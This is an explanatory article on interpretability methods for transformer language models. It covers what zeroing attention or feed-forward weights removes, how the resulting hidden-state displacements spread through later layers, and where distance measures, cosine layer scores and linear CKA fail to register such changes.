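# Measuring how transformer hidden states change after ablating attention or feed-forward blocks

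## What does an ablation remove, and which hidden states are then compared?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a long vector of numbers, and revises those vectors in a stack of layers. A final step turns the last vector into a prediction of the next token. To find out what one part of the network contributes, researchers often disable it and run the same text again. This is called an ablation, or a lesion. They don't retrain the network afterwards, so any difference between the intact and ablated models comes from the missing part and from how the rest of the network responds to its absence.

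Most ablation studies test whether the model still answers correctly or writes sensible text. Four other measures summarise how much the vectors inside the network change. Hidden-state divergence is the distance between the intact and the ablated vectors. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores, from 0 to 1, how similar two sets of vectors are in their internal geometry. Loss of effective rank is a fall in the number of directions that the vectors occupy. Linear probe accuracy shows whether a simple classifier can still predict some property of the text from the vectors. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) used all four on models whose attention or feed-forward weights had been set to zero. To interpret any of these measures, one needs to know what the ablation removed and which vectors were compared.

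### A layer as two additions

Every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat it as a shared channel: each component takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. A hidden state is this vector at a stated layer and token position. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes one layer as two such additions. With h for the vector that enters the layer:

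h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

LN is the normalisation step, which rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before the block uses it and leaves the stream itself unscaled. Attn is the attention block, the only place where information moves between token positions. FFN is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Some models use a different design. GPT-NeoX models, including Pythia, compute both blocks in parallel from h, and OLMo 2 normalises each block's output instead of its input.

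Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so removing a feed-forward block changes the state after that layer by exactly the vector the block would have added. Removing an attention block takes away its output and also changes the input to the same layer's feed-forward block, which then adds a different vector. This second effect is absent in Pythia, where the two blocks share one input. In either case, later layers receive a changed state, so a comparison at the last layer combines the missing output with the resulting changes in the later layers' outputs.

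### Zeroing each of the seven matrices

An attention block has four weight matrices. Let z be the normalised vector at some position. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K turn it into a query Qz and a key Kz, and the score between token t and a token j that it can see is the inner product of Qzₜ and Kzⱼ, divided by a constant. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights αⱼ that sum to one. The value matrix V supplies the content, and the output matrix O carries it back to the stream:

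Attn at position t = O · Σⱼ αⱼ V zⱼ

Real models run several such heads side by side, which changes nothing below. The feed-forward block of most current models has three matrices, gate (G), up (U) and down (D):

FFN(z) = D ( φ(Gz) ⊙ Uz )

Here φ is a curved activation function such as GELU or SiLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

If K is set to zero, every key becomes the zero vector and every score becomes 0, so the softmax gives each of the t visible tokens a weight of 1/t. The block then adds O times the plain average of the value vectors to the stream, so it still mixes the tokens' content but can no longer select among them. Setting Q to zero has the same result. If V or O is zero, the block adds nothing. In the feed-forward block, setting any one of the three matrices to zero makes the output zero. For D and U this is plain multiplication by zero, and for G it follows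 from φ(0) = 0, which holds for both GELU and SiLU.

All of this assumes that the matrices have no biases (constant vectors added after the multiplication). If the ablation leaves a bias in place, several of the results change.

| Matrix set to zero | What the block adds, without biases | What it adds if that matrix's own bias remains |
|---|---|---|
| Query | O times the average value vector | A weighted average, with content preferences that no longer depend on the current token |
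| Key | O times the average value vector | The same average, unless the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys |
| Value | Nothing | One fixed vector at every position |
| Output | Nothing | One fixed vector at every position |
| Gate | Nothing | A linear function of the block's input |
| Up | Nothing | The output of an ordinary, ungated feed-forward block |
| Down | Nothing | One fixed vector at every position |

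The last column matters in practice. Qwen 2.5, which Roll and colleagues also tested, has biases on queries, keys and values and rotates queries and keys by position, so zeroing only its key weights does not produce an even average. The activation function matters too. Oskin trained a variant of a small GPT-2-style model with a sigmoid activation, for which φ(0) is one half, so zeroing the input matrix would leave every unit at that value and the block would add the same vector at every position.

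In a model without biases, then, seven full ablations of one layer yield only three different networks: one with uniform attention, one with no attention output, and one with no feed-forward output. Some results from Roll and colleagues are consistent with this. Fully zeroing the gate matrices in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 3 1B gave the same scores on every reported measure as fully zeroing the up matrices, including a mean response length of 1.0. When they zeroed only 75% of the weights, the mean response lengths differed, at 22.1 and 40.7.

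"Ablating attention" can thus mean either that the block outputs nothing or that it keeps adding an average whose size may be close to that of its normal output. If a study zeroes keys and gates and finds that the gate ablation changes the hidden states more, it has compared an attention block that still adds an average with a feed-forward block that adds nothing. The two ablations also zero different numbers of weights. Over those 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B, the key matrices hold 3.8 million weights and the gate matrices hold 103.5 million.

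### Outputs, masks and means

A block can also be ablated without changing its weights, by multiplying its output by zero before it is added to the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) uses a multiplier of 0 or 1 on each attention head and feed-forward block, applied at every token position. For a whole block without biases, this gives the same result as zeroing O or D.

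For partial ablation, Roll and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with W ⊙ M, where each entry of the mask M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. The severity s takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They do not scale up the surviving weights to compensate, so on average each product Wx shrinks to (1 − s) times its intact value. For queries and keys, this shrinkage makes attention scores smaller and attention flatter, apart from any effect of losing particular weights.

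Masking a matrix also adds noise as well as scaling it down, because the masked weights are chosen at random. Suppose the terms in a product have independent random signs, which is a rough but usable assumption. At severity s, the noise is then √(s/(1 − s)) times the size of the surviving signal, or 0.58 times at s = 0.25 and 1.7 times at s = 0.75. Under the same assumption, masking the down matrix shifts the state just after the block by √s times the shift from removing the whole block, so masking a quarter of the weights produces half the shift. Severity is therefore a poor measure of dose, the size of the disturbance that an ablation causes.

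Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for a block's output, because the later layers were trained with outputs that are seldom near zero. Mean ablation instead uses the block's average output over a set of inputs. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes what varies from input to input and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the block's output on a different input. Both methods keep the network's activations closer to their usual range than zero ablation does.

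*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement value can do harm. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the input, which is the intended effect, but it can also "spoof" the later layers, by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination that the network never met in training. To isolate the first effect, Li and Janson used gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage, and tested it on a task in which GPT-2 small must name the right person at the end of a sentence. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, this constant damaged the model's predictions 11.1% as much as zeroing did and 33.0% as much as mean ablation did. None of these constants carries any information about the input, so most of the harm from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement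 value, not from deleting information.

Switching between zero and mean ablation can change the size of the effects more than the ranking of components. In a factual recall test on GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first layer's feed-forward block highest among 24 groups of components under both methods, although mean ablation is less disruptive. Li and Subramani also repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

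These results concern outputs. When hidden states are compared, part of the measured change may be the later layers' response to vectors unlike any they normally receive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions push internal states away from their natural distribution. They tested techniques other than block zeroing, but their distinction between harmless and harmful displacements also applies here, and a distance between hidden states counts both kinds equally. A displacement is harmless for many purposes if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and harmful if it triggers computations that are normally inactive.

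Roll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and regard their ablations as stress tests, not as descriptions of what a component normally does. As a check, they filled the masked positions with the average of the matrix's weights instead of zero, and got similar results. But averaging weights differs from averaging a block's output. Positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the replacement values were only 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced (4.9% when averaged column by column). Because this is almost the same as using zeros, the similar results are little evidence about unfamiliar states either way.

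### The matrix of hidden states

The comparison uses two matrices of hidden states, X from the intact model and Y from the ablated one. Each has n rows, one per input or token, and d columns, one per coordinate of the residual stream. Each row of X must come from the same token of the same text as the corresponding row of Y.

Centring subtracts each column's mean, so that the states are centred on the origin. For example, the three states (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have mean (2, 1), and centring turns them into (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The second coordinate is the same in all three states, so it becomes zero. A singular value decomposition then finds the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the centred states spread along them. The singular value of each direction is the square root of the summed squared positions along it, here √2 for the first and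 0 for the second. For n states with d coordinates each, the centred matrix has at most n − 1 non-zero singular values, however large d is. Twenty prompts with one state each can therefore give at most 19 directions, even in a model whose states have over a thousand coordinates.

Centring also affects which ablations a measure can tell apart. Zeroing a feed-forward block's output and replacing it with its overall mean give states that, just after the block, differ by the same vector in every row. Centring removes that vector, so a measure on centred states gives the two ablations the same score at that point, while the raw distance from the intact states does not. The centred states begin to differ only in later layers, whose computations are not linear.

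A linear probe uses the same matrix and a label for each row, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. For each label, the probe has a weight vector w and a constant b. It computes the score w·x + b for a state x and predicts the label with the highest score. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) retrains probes after an ablation. It fits a probe at every layer by logistic regression while the network's weights stay frozen.

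### Which states to report

Jiang defines a hidden state throughout as the residual stream immediately after a block (here a whole layer), before any final normalisation. Standard libraries do not reliably return this, and may return the wrong vectors without warning. In Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state in place of attention, each block returns its own output and the earlier stream separately, and the true stream is their sum. Storing only the earlier stream gives states from one block too early. The error, as a distance relative to the size of the true state, is 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end, which is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a severe ablation. On GPT-NeoX models, the last entry in the list of hidden states has already gone through the final normalisation, while all the others have not.

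Library updates can also change which states the code reads. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that from version 4.54 of the Transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers return a plain array instead of a tuple (a group of several items). Code that takes the first item of the tuple still runs, but it now gets the states of only the first text in the batch instead of all the texts. Reimplementing the model in a cleaner library avoids this problem but introduces small numerical differences from the original. When Dumas's tool loads a model, it checks that the arrays have the right shape and that an intervention changes the output.

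Even with correct code, a reported number needs four facts beside it.

- **The layer.** States upstream of an ablation do not change at all. Reading one block too early at the ablated layer would give a divergence of exactly zero.
- **Before or after normalisation.** An ablation that halved every state without turning it would look drastic before normalisation and invisible after it.
- **Which tokens.** *TokDrift* (2025), a study of how models react to differently tokenised program code, takes the last token of each altered stretch, on the ground that it summarises the whole. The first token is a special case. It can attend only to itself, with weight 1 whatever the scores, so zeroing queries or keys in every layer leaves its states untouched. An average over all tokens includes those zeros.
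- **Pooled or not.** Averaging the token states of a text into one row before the comparison lets opposite movements cancel; averaging the distances afterwards does not.

Roll and colleagues matched attention and feed-forward ablations by how much they changed the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, using 20 prompts. Two ablations matched this way may still differ widely in the middle of the network or at other tokens.

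## How far do the hidden states move after an ablation?

The simplest way to compare the intact and ablated models is to measure how far each token's hidden state moves. For one token at one layer, let h be the intact hidden state, h̃ the ablated one, and Δ = h̃ − h the displacement. Hidden-state divergence is the size of Δ. It requires no labels or trained classifier. Researchers can compute it for a single token but usually report an average.

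### Two distances and their averages

The relative L2 distance divides the length of the displacement by the length of the intact state:

relative L2 = ‖h̃ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. A value of 1 means that the state has moved by its own length. The cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two states:

cosine distance = 1 − (h · h̃) / (‖h‖ ‖h̃‖)

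Cosine distance is 0 if the two states point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. It can differ from relative L2 distance. Halving a state without turning it gives a relative L2 distance of 0.5 and a cosine distance of 0. Turning it by 29 degrees without changing its length also gives a relative L2 distance of 0.5, but a cosine distance of 0.125.

The result also depends on how the distances are averaged. Suppose one token's state has length 1,000, another's has length 10, and an ablation moves each by 10. The relative distances are 0.01 and 1, which average 0.505, while total movement divided by total length is about 0.02. In an average over layers, every layer before the ablation contributes a zero, which makes late ablations look milder.

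Neither distance measures predictions. For those, researchers often use the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, p in the intact model and q in the ablated one:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

If an ablation doubles the last hidden state, the relative L2 distance is 1, but the KL divergence is practically zero because the final normalisation undoes the doubling. Conversely, a small displacement can change the predictions a lot if it lies in a direction that the final matrix amplifies strongly.

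### From the missing output to the last layer

Right after a zeroed block, the divergence is the length of the block's missing output divided by the length of the hidden state. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this ratio in the intact Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. It was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The initial change from removing one block can therefore be large or small, depending on where the block is.

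Let f(h) be the output that the next block adds to a state h. The intact state becomes h + f(h), the ablated one becomes h + Δ + f(h + Δ), and the new displacement is

Δ(next) = Δ + f(h + Δ) − f(h)

The first term is the old displacement, which the residual stream carries forward. The other two terms together give the change in the next block's output. The displacement grows if that change points the same way as Δ, and shrinks if it points the opposite way and isn't too large. In an attention block, f also depends on the states of earlier tokens, so a displacement can spread from one token to later ones.

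When Δ is small, the change in the block's output is roughly JΔ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the block's slopes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the resulting size:

‖Δ(next)‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖JΔ‖² + 2 Δ · JΔ

The last term has a large effect over many blocks. Suppose that each of 50 blocks responds with a vector one fifth as long as the displacement. The displacement grows 2.7-fold in total if every response is perpendicular to it, grows about 9,000-fold if every response points along it, and shrinks to almost nothing if every response points against it. The 9,000-fold case matches the upper limit derived in *Beyond Logits* (2026), which states that a block that stretches differences by at most a factor K multiplies the displacement by at most 1 + K. Normalisation complicates this because it weakens a displacement of fixed length more when the stream is longer. *A Theory of Conditional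 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes that only experiments can show whether displacements typically grow or shrink in trained networks.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) displaced the hidden states of Pythia-410M by a distance of 5 at each of layers 8 to 15, either by rotating or by rescaling them. The rotated states were 35.9 away from the intact ones at layer 15 and 123.8 away at the last layer. The rescaled states were 12.7 and 38.9 away. Vardhan and Teja describe this as 24.8-fold and 7.8-fold amplification, but these factors compare the final distance with a single displacement of 5, although the states had been displaced eight times. From layer 15 to the last layer, with no further interventions, the distances grew by similar factors, 3.4 for rotation and 3.1 for rescaling.

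*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports the opposite pattern after adding a steering vector, a fixed vector that represents some concept. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and intact states returned towards 1, and the part of the displacement along the added vector shrank. Growth of the residual stream could explain the rise in similarity, because it makes an unchanged displacement relatively smaller, but it can't explain the shrinkage along the added vector. The displacement may still have moved into other directions instead of disappearing.

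The depth of the ablation also seems to matter. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured the change in each later layer's contribution, f(h + Δ) − f(h). Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, even though the late layers were just as important for the model's predictions.

### Compensation by later layers

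Later components can also make up for part of what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the predicted token. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls when an ablation removes the output and later layers respond.

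For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can disrupt later layers too. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes added more to the token's logit, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

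*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads. Compensation was common but incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where the only step left is the final normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the final vector, normalisation scales what remains of the vector back up.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components are active all along, rather than switching on after damage as the name "Hydra effect" suggests. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and located one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. They then moved this signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion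 to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these 68 counterweights, meaning that they oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. This is good evidence against a switch, but it comes mostly from a single task. On a second task, in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads tested behaved the same way.

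The amount of compensation varies greatly between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used short stories in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, so the model should answer "Mary". They zeroed the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the direct loss was 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M restored all of it, but Pythia-12B was still missing about 0.38 logits. This difference partly fits the idea of counterweights. Some heads normally suppress the retrieved name, by 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model has less suppression to release.

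These studies measured logits, which can recover after an ablation even if the hidden state does not. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, the output depends only on the first, and an ablation shifts the state by (−3, −4). If a later block responds by adding (3, −4), the total shift becomes (0, −8). The output is back to normal, but the hidden state's distance from its intact value has grown from 5 to 8.

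### A few very large coordinates

Both distances are computed from sums over coordinates, which a few very large coordinates can dominate. Shi, Wang and colleagues found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) that the feed-forward block of one early layer in Qwen3-4B makes the first token's state hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the states of other tokens. Most of this size comes from a few coordinates, and it stays almost the same through the middle layers, whatever the input. Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the trigger for such "massive activations" to a single input channel of one feed-forward block in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026).

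Suppose a state has one coordinate of 1,000 and 999 coordinates of 1 or −1. If an ablation flips the sign of all 999 small coordinates, the relative L2 distance is only 0.06 and the cosine distance 0.002. If the ablation removes only the large coordinate, the distances are 1.00 and 0.97. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real case in which almost any two words, even a random pair, had a cosine similarity near 1.000 when the average over tokens included the first token.

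This affects comparisons between attention and feed-forward ablations. A feed-forward block creates the large values, so an ablation that covers this block will remove them, and the first token's divergence will be close to 1 whatever happens to the other coordinates. Roll and colleagues read the last token, which avoids the most direct form of the problem, but ordinary tokens can have milder outliers. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found that one output coordinate of an early GPT-2 feed-forward block had about 100 times the median variance.

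One remedy is to leave out the first token. Another is to leave out the most variable coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left out the top five when comparing hidden states for clean and corrupted text. But the large values also have a function. Shi and colleagues found that attention sinks, in which heads put very large weights on the first token, begin in the layer right after the large values appear. Reporting the divergence both with and without these values is therefore safer.

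### Equal distances, unequal harm

L2 distance captures some changes that the other measures miss. If an ablation adds the same vector to every state, or doubles every state, linear CKA stays the same, but the L2 distance can be large. However, L2 distance does not distinguish harmless displacements from harmful ones.

In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, the rotated and rescaled states started at equal L2 distances from the intact ones but did very different amounts of harm. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss on next-token prediction by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. Rescaling did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement, where at a distance of 5 it cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. Cosine distance measured at the point of intervention would be zero for rescaling, which doesn't change a state's direction, even though it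 lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The pattern was different in models with RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation that most newer models use, so these ratios may not hold for other models.

Kousar and Zia (2026) tested a useful control on image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. For each block, they compared mean ablation with a scrambled version of the same displacement. Shuffling the coordinates preserves the displacement's length and where it enters, but not its content. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the scrambled ones. In MambaVision-T, which mixes attention with another kind of block, the average difference was close to zero. Most of the small damage there came from the size and position of the displacement rather than the loss of what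 the block had computed.

### Cosine distance as a measure of layer importance

Researchers also use cosine distance to decide which layers a model could do without. They measure the distance between each layer's input and output in the intact model, and treat layers with a small distance as unimportant. Removing a layer leaves its input in place of its output, so this distance equals the cosine distance between the intact and ablated states right after the removed layer.

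Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue that the score is unreliable. They prove that for any set of distinct inputs and any score above zero, however small, one can build a transformer in which the lowest-scoring layer has that score, but removing it reduces accuracy from 100% to zero. In their construction, this layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

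Trained networks may not behave like the constructed one, so they also removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested the models on ten datasets. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would be a perfect match. Removing layer 16 of OLMo, which had a low score, reduced accuracy by 66% on average. They also report that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random ordering of the 28 layers would be wrong about 96% of the time.

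Hinostroza and colleagues propose to measure the loss of accuracy directly, as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

relevance = 1 − (ablated accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

An ablated accuracy below chance counts as chance. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 47% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the layer's relevance is 0.6. The scores were compared by removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B, with the layers chosen separately for each of eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 70.0% for the intact model, 67.5% when the accuracy-based score chose the layers, and 59.5% when the cosine score did. Computing the cosine score at the model's output instead of right after the layer gave 57.6%.

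The cosine score still has advantages. Pruning with it took about 9 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based score. The accuracy-based score also depends on having the right test data. When Hinostroza and colleagues used it to choose layers with only C4, a collection of web text, average accuracy fell to 50.2%, while the cosine score gave about 60% whatever data they used. After brief retraining, the two methods were almost equal at this level of pruning.

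Distances can also suggest which layers a model needs least. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) found that deeper layers of Llama 2 changed their input less, except for the last layer. They then tested the model with some of its blocks removed. Dropping the attention blocks from the last third of the 13B model lowered its average benchmark score only from 58.5 to 56.8, while dropping the feed-forward blocks from the same layers lowered it to 48.2. The two ablations removed the same number of blocks but were not matched for how far they moved the hidden states. The larger loss could therefore mean that the feed-forward blocks did more important work, or simply that removing them moved the hidden states further.

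## What does linear CKA measure, and which changes does it miss?

Hidden-state divergence compares each ablated state with its own intact version. Linear CKA compares how the intact states are arranged relative to one another with how the ablated states are arranged. It can fall almost to 0 even when ablation has moved only one state in a thousand.

### Comparing two tables of inner products

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) made linear CKA a standard measure for comparing neural network representations. The calculation starts from the centred matrices X (intact states) and Y (ablated states). The product XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, is an n × n table of the inner products between every pair of intact states. An entry is large and positive if two tokens' states point the same way from the average, and negative if they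 point opposite ways. YYᵀ is the same table for the ablated states.

Linear CKA treats the two tables as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum of products equals ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This gives the usual formula:

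CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In this form the calculation needs only d × d matrices, which saves work when there are more tokens than coordinates.

Suppose four nouns have centred states (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), where the first coordinate separates subjects from objects and the second separates singular from plural. If an ablation sets the second coordinate to zero, the first noun's inner products with the four nouns change from 5, 3, −3 and −5 to 4, 4, −4 and −4. The pattern is similar, and CKA between the original and ablated states is 0.97, although the singular and plural nouns in each role now have identical states. If the ablation sets the first coordinate to zero instead, CKA is 0.24.

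### Shifts, rotations and scale

Shifting all the states by the same vector doesn't change CKA, because the states are centred first. Scaling them all equally doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. Rotating or reflecting the whole set preserves every inner product, so CKA also stays the same. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) state in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that CKA is 1 only if one centred set is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, up to an overall scale.

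Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties for comparing separately trained networks, which may hold the same information with their neurons in a different order. The fifth coordinate of one network then has no special connection with the fifth coordinate of the other. This reason does not apply to ablations, because the intact and ablated models share their coordinates and training has fitted the later layers to particular directions in the residual stream. If an ablation rotated every state by 90 degrees, the later layers could not use their input, but CKA would still be 1. A distance between hidden states would detect the rotation.

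Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignore more changes than linear CKA does. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each set of states, along which the two sets correlate most strongly. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any combination of rotation, stretching and shearing that another linear map can undo. This invariance seems reasonable because changing the next layer's weights could also undo the map.

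A measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps usually can't detect the effect of an ablation when the states have more coordinates than there are inputs. With 20 prompts and 1,000 coordinates, for example, the 20 intact states will almost always be linearly independent, and so will the 20 ablated states. Some invertible linear map then turns the intact states into the ablated ones exactly, so the measure must give the ablated states the same score as an identical copy of the intact ones. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every measure with this invariance, not only for CCA.

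Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a measure based on linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for five variants of CCA. In transformers the gap nearly disappeared, and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. However, they noticed that attention and feed-forward sublayers represent features at different scales, a difference that CCA ignores.

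### Weighting by squared variance

The formula looks different when one writes it in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of the intact states along their i-th component, and let uᵢ be the list of the n tokens' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the ablated states. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

A component that survives the ablation unchanged contributes λᵢ² to the top of this fraction. A component with ten times the variance therefore counts a hundred times as much. If an ablation keeps the k largest components as they were and deletes the rest, the formula simplifies to

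CKA = √(sum of the k largest λᵢ² / sum of all λᵢ²)

Suppose that one component has a variance of 100 and ninety-nine others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting either the large component or all the small ones removes about half of the total variance. But CKA between the original and the result is √(10,000 / 10,099), or 0.995, when the small ones are deleted, and 0.10 when the large one is deleted.

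The orthogonal Procrustes distance weights components less extremely than linear CKA does. It rotates one set of states as close as possible to the other and measures the squared distance that remains. Researchers usually scale both sets to the same total size first, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2. When an ablation deletes components, the distance is 2 − 2√(share of variance kept), so a component counts in proportion to its variance, not its squared variance. The table applies three measures to the same hundred components. Its relative L2 distance is the total displacement of the centred states divided by their total length.

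| Change to the centred states | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | Relative L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 99 small components | 0.995 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Delete the large component | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Halve every state | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse the sign of every state | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Linear CKA can be 0.995 even when ninety-nine directions out of a hundred have been lost. The lost directions may still matter, because a component's variance is a poor guide to its importance to the model. A later block can amplify a direction in which the states barely differ, and a grammatical distinction may be encoded only in such a direction.

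### What to expect from removing one block

Whether a CKA score of 0.97 means almost no change depends on how much one block could change the score at all, which the residual stream limits in a transformer. Gahtan and colleagues consider a stream that is a sum of updates. They assume that the updates are uncorrelated with one another and all have the same covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. CKA between the stream after i updates and after j updates, with i smaller than j, is then i/j.

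The same reasoning gives an expected value for an ablation. Call the shared covariance matrix C. The intact stream adds up L updates, so its covariance is L·C. Removing one update leaves a covariance of (L − 1)·C. The two streams have L − 1 updates in common, so the covariance between them is also (L − 1)·C. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

CKA = (L − 1)² / (L (L − 1)) = (L − 1) / L

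Removing m of the L updates gives (L − m)/L, so removing one of 32 gives 0.969, wherever in the network that update was. A model with 26 layers has 52 blocks, so removing the attention block from half of its layers would give 39/52, or 0.75.

Real models depart from these assumptions in several ways. Later blocks respond to the changed state, which can raise or lower the score. Updates also differ in size. If the missing update had ten times the variance of each of the other 31, CKA would be 31/41, or 0.76. If each update varied along its own separate directions, the rule for deleted components would apply and the score would be √(31/32), or 0.984. Positive correlation between updates also raises the score, because the remaining updates then preserve part of the pattern that the missing one produced. The calculation therefore gives a reference value rather than a prediction. Still, scores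 such as the 0.933 and 0.976 from Roll and colleagues' ablations are less reassuring when compared with 0.969 than with 1.

Measurements on real models suggest that one layer typically changes the hidden states less than the i/j rule implies. Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 web passages through 16 language models and computed CKA between neighbouring layers, finding averages from 0.856 in Pythia-160M to 0.988 in two OLMo 2 models. As with cosine distance, these are also the scores one would get by comparing the intact and ablated models right after a skipped layer. For a network of 32 layers, the i/j rule gives an average of 0.90 between neighbouring layers, but the five models of that depth averaged between 0.964 and 0.988. Correlated updates account for most of the difference.

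Most of the similarity between layers comes from the residual stream, so a high CKA score also does not show that the layers have learned little. Gahtan and colleagues combined the CKA scores for all pairs of layers into a single number, which fell in a similar range for trained models and for the same models with random weights.

### How much can disappear from BERT before CKA registers it

The weighting by squared variance matters in practice if small components contain useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than current ones. They deleted principal components from its 768-coordinate last-layer states one at a time, smallest first, and trained linear probes as they went to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes reached 80% accuracy on the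 full states, compared with 50% for guessing.

The threshold for detecting the damage was the dissimilarity between the hidden states of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. A measure detected the deletion once its dissimilarity between the damaged and original states exceeded that threshold. The comparison included projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the states.

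| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA crossed the threshold only when about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA was more sensitive, but it also reacted strongly to differences that matter little. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a sister model than from any other layer of its own network.

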